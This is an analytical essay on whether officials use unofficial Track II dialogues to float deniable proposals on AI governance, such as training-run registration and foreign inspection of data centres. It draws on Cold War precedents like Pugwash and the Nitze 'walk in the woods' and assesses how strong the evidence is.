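# Track II meetings as deniable trial balloons for AI governance proposals

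## Unofficial dialogues and the proposals they carry

Track II diplomacy consists of unofficial talks between people from rival countries who speak for themselves and not for their governments. Western and Soviet scientists held such talks on nuclear weapons starting in 1957, and American and Chinese experts have held them on artificial intelligence since about 2018. One of the many reasons supporters give for these meetings is that officials can have someone else try out an idea they could not safely raise themselves.

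Suppose an American official who works on AI believes China might accept foreign inspectors in its largest data centres if Chinese inspectors could visit American ones. She cannot easily find out, because if she raises the idea in a negotiation, her counterparts will take it as the position of the United States, and they may treat it as a concession already made, or publish it. The companies that own the American data centres would learn that their government had offered to open them, and members of Congress would ask who had authorised the offer. Even then, China could refuse. But a retired colleague of hers who holds no office is flying to Singapore next month to meet a group of Chinese scientists, and he could raise the idea there unofficially.

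### The three tracks

Diplomats sort such conversations into tracks by who takes part. In Track I, or official diplomacy, ministers and diplomats speak for their governments. The meeting between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on September 20, 2026 was Track I. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that the two countries had agreed to continue talks on AI safety and had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their Washington summit a few days later without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

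Track 1.5 dialogues bring together serving officials and private experts. The officials attend in a personal capacity. Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) says this lets them go beyond their talking points without fear that their comments will become public. One example is a US–China dialogue on nuclear strategy, which first one American research organisation and then another ran from 2004 to 2019. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* lists its participants as think-tank experts, retired officials, and active government and military officials.

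No serving officials take part in Track II proper. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Jones (2015) lists the typical participants as academics, religious leaders, retired senior officials and staff of non-governmental organisations. Talks on AI include computer scientists instead of religious leaders. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommended inviting mainly people with a technical background. By September 2026, NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) had described an informal network of these meetings at think tanks and universities.

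The border between Track 1.5 and Track II is blurry. In *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises donors and has funded several of these dialogues, found the label "track 1.5" of little use because so many participants in nominally private talks have close ties to their governments. Official observers sometimes sit in, and Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission. Guest and colleagues likewise expected the Chinese side to have closer government connections on average than the American side, and noted the same imbalance between Soviet and American scientists in the Cold War. A Chinese professor who speaks favorably of inspection may therefore be giving her own opinion or one that somebody in Beijing has cleared, and her American listeners often cannot tell which.

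Private donors pay for much of this. Founders Pledge estimates that a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000, mostly for hotel and conference rooms and for briefings before and after. Its own grants include $100,000 for a US–China AI dialogue that the Brookings Institution organises and €115,000 for a session on AI and biological risks. It defends good hotels, business-class flights and evening drinks as part of the method. Organisers told its researcher that the real progress happens at the bar, and that Chinese participants often read prepared statements in formal sessions and speak more candidly outside them. Participants with a half-formed idea about inspectors would presumably also raise it informally, if at all.

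A forum can lose credibility because of who funds it. Guest and colleagues wrote that the Pugwash conferences, the best-known Cold War example, seem to have lost credibility in the United States because so much of their funding came from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom critics saw as biased towards communism. They advised organisers of AI dialogues to look for nonpartisan funders with no reputation as hawks or doves.

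### What participants may repeat, and to whom

Organisers usually hold these meetings under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use the information they receive but not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York organisation, applied the rule in May 2026 to three conferences with participants from the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, according to its *Forum on Asia Pacific-Security’s Track II Dialogues* (2026). The usual justification, given in an article in the magazine Canadian Government Executive, is that people who need not fear attribution will propose and explore ideas that an official could not entertain.

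The rule protects speakers' names but lets participants repeat their ideas. A participant may tell a ministry at home that someone at the meeting suggested mutual inspection of data centres. Guest and colleagues saw another advantage, which is that a useful proposal is less likely to become controversial when nobody outside the meeting knows who made it. They had in mind secrecy from the public, and did not think that organisers could or should hide the guest list from governments.

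Governments hear a good deal about these meetings. Founders Pledge found that both sides tend to have an unspoken agreement to brief their own officials, and many dialogues run on the understanding that participants arrive with instructions from their governments. Practitioners use the term "transfer" for passing ideas from the meeting to officials. USIP says transfer can include confidential briefings and memos, as well as speeches and op-eds when the intended audience is the public.

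A May 2024 meeting in Thailand shows how Track II participants keep their government informed. Retired American officials and other experts met Chinese counterparts there to work on standards for testing military AI. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), the American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices before leaving, and had arranged to review the outcomes with them afterwards. A former senior US official in the group, who spoke anonymously, described a less formal version, in which retired officials visit old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". The same person assumed that somebody at every meeting was assigned to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind, because a report sent through Chinese intelligence would reach Beijing faster.

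Founders Pledge suggests that confidentiality is useful even if everyone reports home, because participants can report side conversations selectively. It says they know that others can easily monitor the formal sessions, so they use those sessions to put their official position on record. The Logan Act of 1799, which makes some unauthorised negotiation with foreign governments a crime, also gives American participants a reason to keep their government informed and to make clear that they do not represent it.

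Officials can use a briefing before departure to suggest ideas for the travellers to mention, but they don't necessarily do so. The Pentagon meeting that DefenseScoop described was about the team's own plans, and an official may attend such a briefing only to avoid surprises.

### Registration and inspection

The proposals at issue here are intrusive, and two recur in discussions of AI. The first is training-run registration. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model by processing enormous amounts of data, often on many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Registration would require developers to tell an authority about any run above a certain size, or any model above a certain capability. Licensing is stricter because the developer must also wait for permission. In 2023, Guest and colleagues suggested that unofficial dialogues discuss licensing the most advanced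 training runs, evaluating models for safety before release, and tracking compute clusters, which are large groups of linked chips. They took these proposals from published research and cautioned organisers against assuming that the proposals were desirable or feasible.

Registering new AI models might be little more than paperwork within one country, but a register that a rival could read would reveal which companies had a new model under way, roughly how large it was and when it might be ready. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls this danger "unintended capabilities disclosure", meaning the unintended spread of information about how far a country or developer has got with AI that has offensive or dual uses. Founders Pledge imagines a case in which one state's intelligence agencies suspect that another is about to begin a major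 training run, and have to rely on contacts among the other side's scientists to confirm it. With a shared register, they could confirm it directly. Registration appeals to anyone who wants to prevent a dangerous race because it would expose this information, and a security ministry would resist it for the same reason.

International inspection would go further by having foreign or international personnel, or instruments they trust, check whether a state was keeping an AI agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how this could work. Inspectors might visit sites where they suspect an undeclared cluster, or check that a data centre has no hidden rooms. Cameras could show whether anyone had tampered with the chips or moved them. Records from suppliers of specialised components, and satellite images, including infrared ones, could point to undeclared buildings. Even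 with all these methods, a well-hidden facility, such as one under water, or training spread across many small sites would be hard to detect.

The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff visit nuclear plants and interview scientists and employees. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats such inspections as a long-term goal for AI. It notes that states did not settle on a model agreement for nuclear inspections until the early 1970s, thirteen years after the IAEA was founded.

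Companies would worry first about trade secrets. An inspector who can establish what a data centre is doing may also learn how a company trains its models, which rivals would pay a great deal to know. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its secrets. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* concludes that inspectors should visit only the largest clusters, under rules designed with that fear in mind. Uranium enrichment plants mostly belong to states or to firms under close state control, but the leading American AI data centres belong to private companies, so an official who floated inspection would be offering access to sites the government doesn't own.

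Armed forces also object, because inspectors visiting AI data centres on military installations could pick up sensitive information unrelated to the agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore includes, among its possible measures, a rule that would keep AI data centres off military installations. Even for data centres elsewhere, location is sensitive. Each state would need to declare where its computing power is so that inspectors could visit, and in a war an enemy could use the declaration as a list of targets.

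The two countries seem far from accepting this, judging by a smaller matter. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop doubted that either government would let the other lead an investigation into its military after a weapons accident. The official said China probably wouldn't let America's National Transportation Safety Board come and investigate. The group in Thailand worked on common standards for such investigations instead.

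### The claim

Officials can have an unofficial participant raise an intrusive proposal, such as registration of training runs or foreign inspection of data centres, and use the other side's reaction to judge whether it is worth pursuing. If the reaction is bad, they can disown the proposal because nobody with authority made it.

Those two sentences claim only that such meetings could work this way, but people who repeat them usually also imply something about what officials have done. We can test much of the first claim by reasoning, for instance about whether the denial would be believable and whether a government would learn anything from the reactions of unofficial people. Testing the second requires records or testimony that an official originated or approved a particular idea before someone else voiced it. Few of these will exist, because the practice is designed to leave no names behind.

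Practitioners have mostly addressed the first part. The account closest to the claim comes from an anonymous Founders Pledge interviewee, who described officials suggesting that Track II participants "float" an idea to gauge the other state's interest, so that diplomats can decide whether to raise it formally. The passage mentions no actual proposal, and Founders Pledge says it set out to describe ways dialogues might work, not to prove that they do. Staats, at USIP, also writes of "trial balloon" policy ideas, but she places them in Track 1.5, where serving officials are present and can ask for reactions themselves. R. David Edelman, a former US official who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that Track II lets people explore ideas while "governments have total deniability in the outcomes".

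Edelman also described a quite different service. He said officials do not have time for 100-hour dialogues and 50-page studies, and they hope outside experts will come up with more creative directions than their own. Here the idea begins with the experts, and a government picks it up later or ignores it. An outsider who saw only the meeting and the eventual policy could easily confuse the two processes.

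### Three forums

Most of the evidence comes from a few series of meetings. The Pugwash conferences on nuclear arms began in July 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at Eaton's expense. Participants came in a personal capacity and met in private, though the Soviet Academy of Sciences made sure to send people with influence over Soviet decision-makers. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001), one of the founders, recalled that the Soviet government and later Western governments tried to use the conferences for their own purposes, but he believed that Pugwash had kept its independence.

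The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue brings together former officials and experts from the United States and China to discuss AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, runs it with Tsinghua University in Beijing, and by July 2026 it had been going for seven years. Edelman says mutual interest sustains it in the absence of mutual trust.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of Chinese and Western scientists, with the nonprofit FAR.AI as the umbrella organisation. In *The National Academies’ Conclave on Great Powers and Extreme Risks*, Founders Pledge lists IDAIS among the dialogues that it and its members have funded. Unlike most Track II groups, the IDAIS scientists publish joint statements, so anyone can read what they propose.

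## What makes a proposal a trial balloon

An interviewee in Christian Ruhl's report for Founders Pledge briefly describes officials asking Track II participants to "float" an idea. Ruhl adds that the practice spares diplomats embarrassments that could set back the official talks, and can help them find a way around an impasse.

Ruhl writes only that officials "may" do this, and gives no country or year. He also doesn't say whether the interviewee had sent a trial balloon, carried one, or only heard that people do this. His footnote cites a remark by Rosarie Tucci of USIP that unofficial talks offer flexible settings "to test ideas", which is no more specific. Yet later in the report, Ruhl uses this possibility, mentioned by one person, as part of his case for funding dialogues. He argues that dialogues pick out ideas that could work internationally, because the Chinese will make it clear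 if they don't like a proposal, and he refers the reader back to trial balloons.

### Three conditions

The passage does describe a sequence of events that a historian could look for in a real case. For a proposal to count as a trial balloon, three things must have happened:

1. Officials originated the idea, or approved it before anyone voiced it.
2. Someone without office, the carrier, voiced it to the other side, so that the officials could disown it.
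3. The reaction reached officials who could act on it.

An official who tells a delegation "you might ask them about reciprocal visits to data centres" has approved a particular idea. Merely discussing a delegation's plans with it, as Pentagon officials did before the 2024 meeting in Thailand, is not enough. If the official suggests the question without telling her superiors, she is testing the idea, but her government is not. She can still use the answer when she decides whether to put the idea in a memo. That seems enough to count as a trial balloon, as long as nobody later describes it as a move by Washington.

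If no official originated or approved the idea, it is an expert's proposal, as most ideas at Track II meetings probably are. Officials may still learn a lot from how the other side reacts to it. But they did not help choose what to ask, and if they later say the idea was not theirs, they are telling the truth.

A government that floats a proposal without an unofficial carrier is sounding out the other side officially, as when one of its diplomats says over dinner that he is speaking personally. It can disown his remarks too, but it has to disown its own employee, and the listener has good reason to think he was speaking for somebody.

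If the reaction never gets back to the officials, they have taken the risk of floating the idea and learned nothing. This could easily happen. The carrier may write a report that nobody reads, or the official who asked her to raise the idea may lose his job in an election before she can report back.

### Cases near the border

Scientists sometimes devise an idea that governments take up later, as Pugwash participants seem to have done with unmanned seismic detectors in the early 1960s. If no official sent the idea out, it was not a trial balloon, however much it influenced policy. But it can become one later. Suppose scientists work out a scheme for counting AI chips, and a year later an official who has read about it asks one of them to mention it again in Beijing. Only the second conversation is a trial balloon. To show that a conversation was a trial balloon, one therefore has to show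 that officials were involved before it took place, not just at some point.

A message may also satisfy all three conditions without being a proposal. In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea as an "October surprise". A former American policymaker, then at the Defense Department, told Founders Pledge that worried Chinese officials had "sent signals through some of our track 2 dialogues", and also through Track 1.5 dialogues. The message reached the department's leaders, who telephoned their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. In one such call, General Mark Milley reportedly promised his counterpart, General Li, that he would call him beforehand if the United States were ever going to attack.

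On this account officials originated the message, unofficial people carried at least some of it, and the answer reached officers who could act on it. But the Chinese were using the dialogues as a back channel, a private route for messages between governments, and not to test an idea. They offered nothing that Washington could accept or refuse, and they had no wish to disown the fear, because they needed the Americans to believe that it was real and came from the top. The three conditions therefore apply only to proposals. The episode does suggest that a sufficiently urgent message from a Track II meeting can reach the leaders of a defence ministry, though a suggestion about registering training runs would probably reach them more slowly.

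The most famous deniable proposal of the Cold War is harder to classify. In November 1981 American and Soviet diplomats began talks in Geneva on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, which could reach almost any target in Western Europe. In response, NATO planned to deploy the American Pershing II ballistic missile and a slower American cruise missile from 1983. President Reagan's official position was the "zero option", under which the Soviets would scrap their missiles and the Americans would not deploy theirs. Paul Nitze led the American delegation and Yuli Kvitsinsky led the Soviet one. After eight months they had made no progress.

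On July 17, 1982, Nitze and Kvitsinsky went for a walk in the woods outside Geneva, where Nitze showed Kvitsinsky a set of papers he had prepared. In them, Nitze explained why both sides needed a package deal, assumed that Moscow would never accept zero on both sides, listed possible concessions, and ended with fifteen elements of a compromise. Under this compromise, the Americans would give up the Pershing II and deploy only cruise missiles, and the Soviets would cut their SS-20s. Nitze had not cleared any of the papers with the White House or the State Department, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*.

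This looks much like a trial balloon. The conversation was private, it concerned an idea that neither government could safely propose, and both governments could disown it. Both did so, as Time's *A Soviet Walkout* recounts. But Nitze was the chief American negotiator, and the president had authorised him to explore "any possibility of significant movement" with his opposite number. On July 29, within days of the conversation, Richard Boverie, who handled arms control on the National Security Council staff, wrote to the national security adviser that Nitze had "gone far beyond his instructions" and might have undercut the zero option by discussing an alternative with the Soviets. He added that allies who had backed the zero option could accuse the administration of double-dealing. An unofficial messenger is useful because they are less likely to do this sort of damage.

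It is also unclear who sent the idea. Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker* says Nitze took it "upon himself" to overcome the inertia in Washington, and no superior approved the package beforehand. Nitze could count as the sender, since he was an official and originated the idea, but then he was also its carrier. His superiors could disown it only by saying that their own ambassador had acted without permission.

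The reaction reached people who could act on it. Nitze telephoned Eugene Rostow, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the next day, and on July 27 he took the national security adviser through the papers. *Update to the Rostow/Nitze Package Deal* (1982), written in October by the chief of the CIA's arms control intelligence staff, describes a private meeting at the State Department. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the zero option, had argued that the Soviets had rejected the package and that alternatives no longer needed study. The group decided that the study had to go ahead, and Perle agreed to use the question of nuclear-armed aircraft as a cover for it. By the following spring Reagan was publicly offering an interim agreement that would leave both sides with some missiles. In the walk in the woods, then, an idea that looked unofficial went out and a reaction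 came back, but Nitze held office and had come up with the idea himself.

In November 1983, shortly before the missiles were due in West Germany, Kvitsinsky telephoned Nitze late at night and met him the next day in Geneva's Botanic Garden. Speaking "under instructions", he suggested that Washington might propose that each side reduce by 572, which would have cancelled the entire American deployment. Nitze received instructions to refuse on November 16. The next day, Time reported, Soviet ambassadors in five allied capitals delivered letters attributing the proposal to Nitze. Soviet officials had plainly designed an idea that they could disown, but they tried to attribute it to the Americans rather than have a private person voice it.

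The IDAIS scientists sign their public joint statements and hope governments will follow the recommendations. Founders Pledge thinks such statements may put more pressure on governments than private briefings do. Pressing a government to adopt an idea is almost the opposite of testing the idea on its behalf, but a statement could do both. If an official in Beijing had approved a paragraph on registering AI models to see how Washington would react, that paragraph would be a trial balloon even though the rest of the statement was a petition, and readers couldn't tell from the wording.

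Governments also make offers that they expect the other side to refuse. These differ from trial balloons, which officials send to find out an answer they don't know. At a National Security Council meeting in October 1981, Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, argued for the zero option because the Soviets would "certainly reject" it. He thought he knew their answer and wanted an audience to hear it. Whether they rejected or accepted the offer, he said, they "would be set back on their heels" and the Americans would look like the "White Hats". A year later William Casey, the director of central intelligence, warned Reagan that Moscow was about to make "an unacceptable but publicly appealing offer" of its own. The quotations come from records used in *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*.

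In ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), excerpts from interviews with American diplomats, Thomas Graham, a lawyer at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, recalled that the Reagan administration also demanded on-site inspection. People at the time thought that was unattainable too. A government that calls for foreign inspectors in AI data centres could be sincere, or it could be counting on a refusal.

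Then in 1987 the two countries signed a treaty that abolished the missiles. Historians know what Weinberger wanted from the zero option only because somebody took notes at the October 1981 meeting. Someone who knew only Reagan's 1981 speech and the treaty would naturally think the proposal was sincere and had needed six years to succeed.

### Four grades of evidence

Notes of that sort are the best evidence. For a Track II trial balloon, the ideal document would be an official's written instruction, from before the meeting, asking a particular participant to raise a particular idea. A record of the briefing afterwards would be nearly as good. Such papers establish the order of events, and their writers did not yet know the outcome. They can still be wrong. Officials write memos to protect themselves and to win arguments with other departments. The person who wrote the CIA memo wasn't certain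 what his own meeting had decided about secrecy, and put "I believe" in brackets after one of the conclusions.

The next best thing is a participant who describes, under her own name and not too long afterwards, what passed between her and the officials. If a retired diplomat says that a deputy assistant secretary asked her to mention mutual inspections in Beijing, the deputy assistant secretary can contradict her, and both have reputations to lose. But such witnesses usually know only part of what happened. In the interviews that ADST published, Graham blames Perle for the end of Nitze's package. He remembers that the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured it and that Reagan was well disposed towards it, until Perle came back from a trip and had Weinberger ask for a second meeting. Peter Swiers, who worked at the State Department, remembers going to tell Nitze that his own department would not support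 the package, because the missiles would be too hard to verify and the allies had committed themselves to the zero option. Both accounts may be true, but a historian who had only one of them would credit or blame only one department.

Anonymous testimony and testimony given decades later are both weaker than this. Graham gave his interview in 2001, nineteen years after the walk in the woods. He recalled that when the talks resumed, neither Nitze nor Kvitsinsky brought up the deal and "it just went away". But the CIA memo of October 1982 refers to a Soviet rejection of the package at the start of that round, and the memo is more likely to be right. Graham was well informed, had helped to recruit Nitze and spoke under his own name, yet he seems to have forgotten that the Soviets answered, which is the fact that would matter most if the deal had been a trial balloon.

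The Founders Pledge interview about floating ideas belongs near the bottom because its source is anonymous and describes no particular event. The story about 2020 is also anonymous, but it is considerably better because it describes a specific year, fear and result, and a reader can compare it with other accounts of Milley's call.

The weakest evidence that a proposal was a trial balloon is that people discussed it at an unofficial meeting and a government later adopted it. Ruhl, writing for Founders Pledge, retells an example from the historian Niall Ferguson. Henry Kissinger attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s. In Prague in 1967, Antonín Šnejdárek, who had ties to both Pugwash and Czech intelligence, told him that the Soviets feared a rapprochement between the United States and China. Kissinger became national security adviser two years later and helped bring about that rapprochement.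 Ruhl doesn't think we can confidently credit Pugwash. Kissinger knew the history of the European balance of power well, and anyone in his job might have noticed that China and the Soviet Union had started fighting each other.

Even if the conversation in Prague did influence Kissinger, we couldn't tell from the sequence of events why it took place. Šnejdárek had done intelligence work, so someone may have told him what to say, but he might also have been gossiping or warning an American he liked. Kissinger would have flown home with the same information in each case.

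### Missing records and generous claims

An official who wants to be able to deny an idea will avoid writing it down. She will mention it to the carrier in a corridor, and the carrier will report back in conversation. If the other side dislikes the idea, everyone involved has a reason to forget it. If the other side likes it, the government will probably prefer to present it as its own. Even the records of the walk in the woods, whose participants were officials with staff and files, took a long time to become public. The people at the October 1982 meeting apparently agreed never to discuss the subject on insecure telephones and to move papers only in sealed envelopes, and the CIA did not release the memo until 2007.

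A missing record is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and how weak depends on the claim. Suppose, for illustration, that one trial balloon in ten leaves a trace that historians can find. If they look for a trace of a single alleged case and find none, the odds that it happened fall only to 0.9 of what they were. But if someone claims that officials did this thirty times, the chance that all thirty left no trace is 0.9 to the thirtieth power, or about 4%. This calculation assumes that each record survives or disappears independently of the others, which is roughly reasonable for the Cold War because different people in several countries kept files that archives have since partly opened. If those archives contain no trace of trial balloons, that counts against the idea that they were routine. The assumption is not reasonable for recent talks on AI, because nearly all the official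 files on them are still closed, so the lack of documents about those talks is not yet much evidence.

The lack of records can't be a reason to believe the practice exists. Supporters of the claim sometimes argue, correctly, that one would expect secrecy if the practice were real, but one would also expect to find no records if it didn't exist.

The existing testimony probably overstates the influence of Track II in general. Founders Pledge admits that self-promotion makes some claims about historical successes hard to evaluate. It also advises donors to avoid dialogues with no connection to policymaking and to look for organisers who already have policy networks and can get important people to attend. This advice is sensible, but it gives organisers applying for grants a reason to overstate their contacts with officials.

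Journalists and their readers can read official backing into unofficial talks even when nobody has claimed it. In 2023 NBC News reported that a group of former American officials had held "secret talks" about the war in Ukraine with prominent Russians, and that some of them had met Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, in New York. Some readers took this for a move towards official negotiations, and one wanted the Biden administration to disavow it. In *Please Stop Breathlessly Reporting Every Unofficial U.S. Interaction with Russia, Please*, the political scientist Drezner pointed out that several of the Americans were Republicans who had served under Republican presidents, and he doubted that they were close to Biden's officials. Their former job titles had been enough to suggest government backing. Drezner thinks participants in such talks can, at best, float ideas that officials could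 not risk saying aloud, but that this seldom produces results.

Experts are less tempted to exaggerate their role as carriers of other people's proposals. A scholar gets more credit for inventing an idea than for delivering somebody else's, and a Chinese scientist who admitted that a ministry had supplied her suggestions would find her foreign colleagues more guarded at the next meeting. Experts who promote themselves therefore tend to say that they had the idea and governments followed. Some of these accounts may describe trial balloons but leave out the official who asked the expert to speak.

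Writers on Track II tend to cite the same few successes, chiefly the Pugwash conferences, the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians, and the Iran nuclear deal. Drezner says that most such initiatives "go nowhere". Even if every famous initiative had participants who briefed their governments, that shows little unless we also know how many of the forgotten initiatives did. The distortion is worse for trial balloons, because sending one can be worthwhile even when the other side rejects the idea. Officials then know to drop it and have lost nothing, but the case produces no treaty and nobody lists it as a success.

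Counting cases systematically would help, but few people have tried. The study that supporters cite is Böhmelt (2010), *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, which compares conflict mediation by official bodies, by unofficial ones such as individuals and non-governmental organisations, and by both together. Official mediators generally did best, which Böhmelt attributes to their greater leverage and resources, but combined efforts could do better than either track alone. Founders Pledge says combined efforts beat purely official ones by a factor of 1.2, but it quotes a sentence from the article in which the gain is "about 20 percentage points". These are different quantities. If official mediation alone succeeded in 40% of conflicts, a gain of 20 points would raise the rate to 60%, a factor of 1.5.

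Ruhl calls the figure weak evidence, whatever its correct value. Parties to milder disputes may be more willing to accept mediation, unofficial organisers may choose easy conflicts, and people who badly want a settlement may invite more mediators of every kind. Böhmelt used a statistical model to correct for this, because mediated conflicts are not a random sample, but the model may not account for why some of them attracted both tracks.

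The study also has very little to do with trial balloons. It concerns third parties who mediate other people's conflicts, whereas the participants in a US–China dialogue on AI come from the two rivals themselves. It also compares types of mediator, not the sources of their ideas. If a charity worker helped foreign diplomats end a war, that would count as a success for the combined tracks even if no official had asked her to float a proposal.

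## What deniability protects and when it fails

The case for sending a trial balloon through a Track II meeting begins with an official who has an idea and is afraid to propose it. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An official proposal has costs even if the other side refuses it.
2. Someone without office can voice the same idea and spare the government most of those costs.
3. Officials can therefore explore ideas that they could not put on the table themselves.

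### The costs of an official proposal

Deniability most obviously protects officials from attack at home. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, writes that leaders who openly approach an enemy risk their reputations, positions and even lives, because contact can look like weakness or a readiness to give up principles. He was writing about conflicts like the one in Northern Ireland, where just talking to the other side was a scandal. American and Chinese officials already talk to each other openly about AI, so their risk comes from what they propose. If an American official offered to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, her opponents in Congress could attack her for it whether or not Beijing accepted.

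Allies may also be alarmed. In 1982 Reagan's staff worried that European governments would accuse them of double-dealing over Nitze's package, and the Biden administration later had to keep promising "nothing about Ukraine without Ukraine". If Washington offered China inspections, allied countries that host American companies' data centres would want to know whether the offer included those sites.

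A proposal also reveals what a government would accept. Pruitt cites the strategist Fred Iklé's rule of open negotiation "that concessions must not be withdrawn". An American delegation that offers ten inspections a year will find it hard to go back to five, and the Chinese can refuse the ten and ask for fifteen next time.

Finally, the other side can quote the proposal, perhaps years later and to a different audience. China could tell other countries that Washington itself had once thought foreign inspection compatible with trade secrets. It could also publish the offer. In *Former U.S. Official Shares Details of Secret 'Track 1.5' Diplomacy With Moscow* (Manley, 2023), a former American official described a similar case, saying the Russians had leaked details of confidential negotiations in early 2022, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and had made the process far more difficult.

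These drawbacks are real, but people who make this argument tend to compare a trial balloon with the kind of official proposal that has the most drawbacks. Officials can also talk quietly among themselves, without an outsider. Pruitt describes a deadlocked contract negotiation in which a company's representative invited his government counterpart out for coffee. They went to the government man's office instead, where he named a figure between the two sides' positions, and the other man said he could probably sell it to his people.

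Not every intrusive idea is dangerous to mention. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026, someone in the hallway told R. David Edelman that the world needed an IAEA for AI. An official could probably repeat that suggestion without much risk. She would be in more trouble if she said how many inspectors Washington would admit, which buildings they could enter, and what they could look at. Deniability is therefore most useful for detailed offers. These are also the hardest to disown, because a retired diplomat who knows exactly how many sites her government would open has evidently been talking to someone in it.

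### Edelman's "total deniability"

On a Brookings podcast of July 1, 2026, recorded at the same conference, Edelman said that governments have "total deniability in the outcomes" of Track II. Ryan Hass, also a former official, asked Edelman what he would tell people who doubted that private citizens could help. Edelman replied that participants can safely explore "not policies, but ideas" for how the two countries' policies might overlap.

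Edelman was talking about outcomes and didn't mention officials planting proposals, so this wasn't an endorsement of trial balloons. He went on to compare Track II with a UN group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, in which he had taken part for years. He said governments could walk away from that group's conclusions or pick up some of them. A government can't credibly deny its connection to such a group, but it can credibly say that it never agreed to adopt the group's conclusions.

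A government is almost entirely free to ignore a Track II result, and it can do so honestly. Officials can also truthfully deny that an idea came from them if they had nothing to do with it. But if they sent it, they must lie or choose their words very carefully, and the denial works only if people believe them.

### Carriers who are hard to disown

According to Pruitt, leaders whose secret contacts are exposed can say that the reports are wrong, that they describe some innocent event, or that the people involved had no authority. The existence of AI dialogues is often announced publicly, so the governments involved can usually say only that the participants had no authority. Whether that claim is believable depends on who the participants are.

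Recent officials are the hardest to disown. Founders Pledge suggests that Track II dialogues could include political appointees who have just lost their jobs, and it compares the role of partisan think tanks to that of a "government-in-waiting". These people can convey proposals well because they know the subject and can call their former colleagues. But Chinese participants will assume that someone who left the State Department last spring and hopes to return knows what her friends there think. A computer scientist who has never worked for the government is easier to disown, but the official testing a proposal through her may barely know her, and she may put the question badly.

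Pruitt's ideal intermediary has an ordinary reason to see both sides and keeps secrets well. His example is Alec Reid, a Catholic priest who linked Gerry Adams of Sinn Féin, the IRA's political wing, with the British and Irish governments. Reid gave no interviews until well after the parties had signed and ratified the Good Friday Agreement. An AI researcher who attends conferences in both countries also has a good reason to travel, but has many more colleagues they might tell about the talks.

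A participant's visible ties to the state can also weaken deniability. Guest and colleagues give the example of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading AI model developer funded by the central government and the city of Beijing. If one of its researchers suggested a shared register of training runs, Americans would take the suggestion as semi-official, and the Chinese government would struggle to convince them otherwise. That government has no opposition party to fear, so it may need less protection at home than Washington does. But it would still want to hide its bargaining position from the Americans, which would be hard to do if the suggestion came from an Academy researcher.

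One side can still have deniability when the other has none. The Palestine Liberation Organization sent officials to all twelve secret meetings in Norway that produced the 1993 Oslo Accords. Israel sent two university professors, who were in close touch with members of its government, to the first five meetings and officials to the other seven. To explain the difference, Pruitt cites the political scientist Daniel Lieberfeld, who argues that governments face more political danger from such talks than rebels do and worry more about granting their opponents legitimacy. In talks on AI, the United States may be in Israel's position, since it has to worry about Congress and the companies that own the data centres.

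Even a well-chosen carrier may not preserve deniability if somebody talks to a journalist. Between 1990 and 1993 Britain communicated with Martin McGuinness, Adams's lieutenant, through an intermediary connected to British intelligence. A reporter exposed the channel, and the parties had to close it. They could keep communicating only because other channels were also open.

### The 2023 talks with Russians

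The leaked 2023 talks about Ukraine are an example of a government having to disown an unofficial meeting in public. NBC News reported on July 6 that the former American officials involved wanted to prepare for possible negotiations. Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, and Charles Kupchan, a fellow there, were among those who met with Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, for several hours in April. The topics included Russian-held territory that Ukraine might never be able to liberate. Responsible Statecraft's *Diplomacy Watch* classed the meeting as Track 1.5 because Lavrov held office, although the Americans did not.

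According to two of NBC's sources, the administration knew about the talks but had not directed them, and the Americans who saw Lavrov later told the White House what had happened. The meeting thus had people outside government to carry ideas and a way for the response to reach officials. The dispute was over whether any official had approved an idea beforehand. A State Department spokesperson told Landay and Lewis of Reuters that the administration "did not sanction those discussions".

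When a reporter asked about the story the next day, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, confirmed that the meeting with Lavrov had happened (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). He said the government had not taken part, passed messages through it or used it to pursue diplomacy, "direct, indirect, or otherwise". He did not say that the government had been unaware of it. The same day, in *Jaw to Jaw*, Haass (2023) called such meetings "conversations, not negotiations", in which people can test new ideas and speak only for themselves. He added that "relevant government officials are kept informed".

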